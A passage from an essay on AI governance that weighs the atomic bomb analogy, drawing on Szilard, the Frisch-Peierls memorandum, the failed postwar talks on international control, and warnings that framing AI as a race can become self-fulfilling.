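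Szilard's case suggests that averting a danger can be harder than seeing it early. He was right about the physics and worked tirelessly, but it is still difficult to point to much that he changed. In terms of the second rule, he had the probability and the loss about right, but one person could avert only a small share of that loss. Frisch and Peierls had more effect, even though their estimate was much less accurate, because their memorandum reached a government at war, which set up a committee to examine it.

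After the bomb, the United States and the Soviet Union discussed placing atomic energy under international control, but the negotiations had failed by the end of 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe find that a frightening technology can create wide support for proposals that would normally seem naive, though that support can be shallow and cynical. Governments mostly muddled through with poor information and short-term aims. An AI threshold that depends on lasting international agreement would have to hold up under the same conditions.

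They are careful about how much one case can prove, because a single shock could have changed the outcome. They advise readers to study how people at the time handled information and formed their beliefs, instead of reasoning backwards from the outcome. This advice also applies to the memorandum. Frisch and Peierls's request for a sample of uranium-235 to test their own estimate is better evidence that they reasoned well than the bomb's success, which is weak evidence. Ord also warns against relying too heavily on the atomic bomb and suggests comparing it with the space race, radar and the sequencing of the human genome, or with slower developments such as semiconductors.

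The comparison may also influence the people who make it. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* observes that AI development could resemble the Manhattan Project because governments deliberately imitate it. An official who thinks of AI as the next atomic bomb will look for a rival to race, like wartime Germany, and a secret to guard, and may treat even a rough estimate of a threshold as a reason to reach it first.
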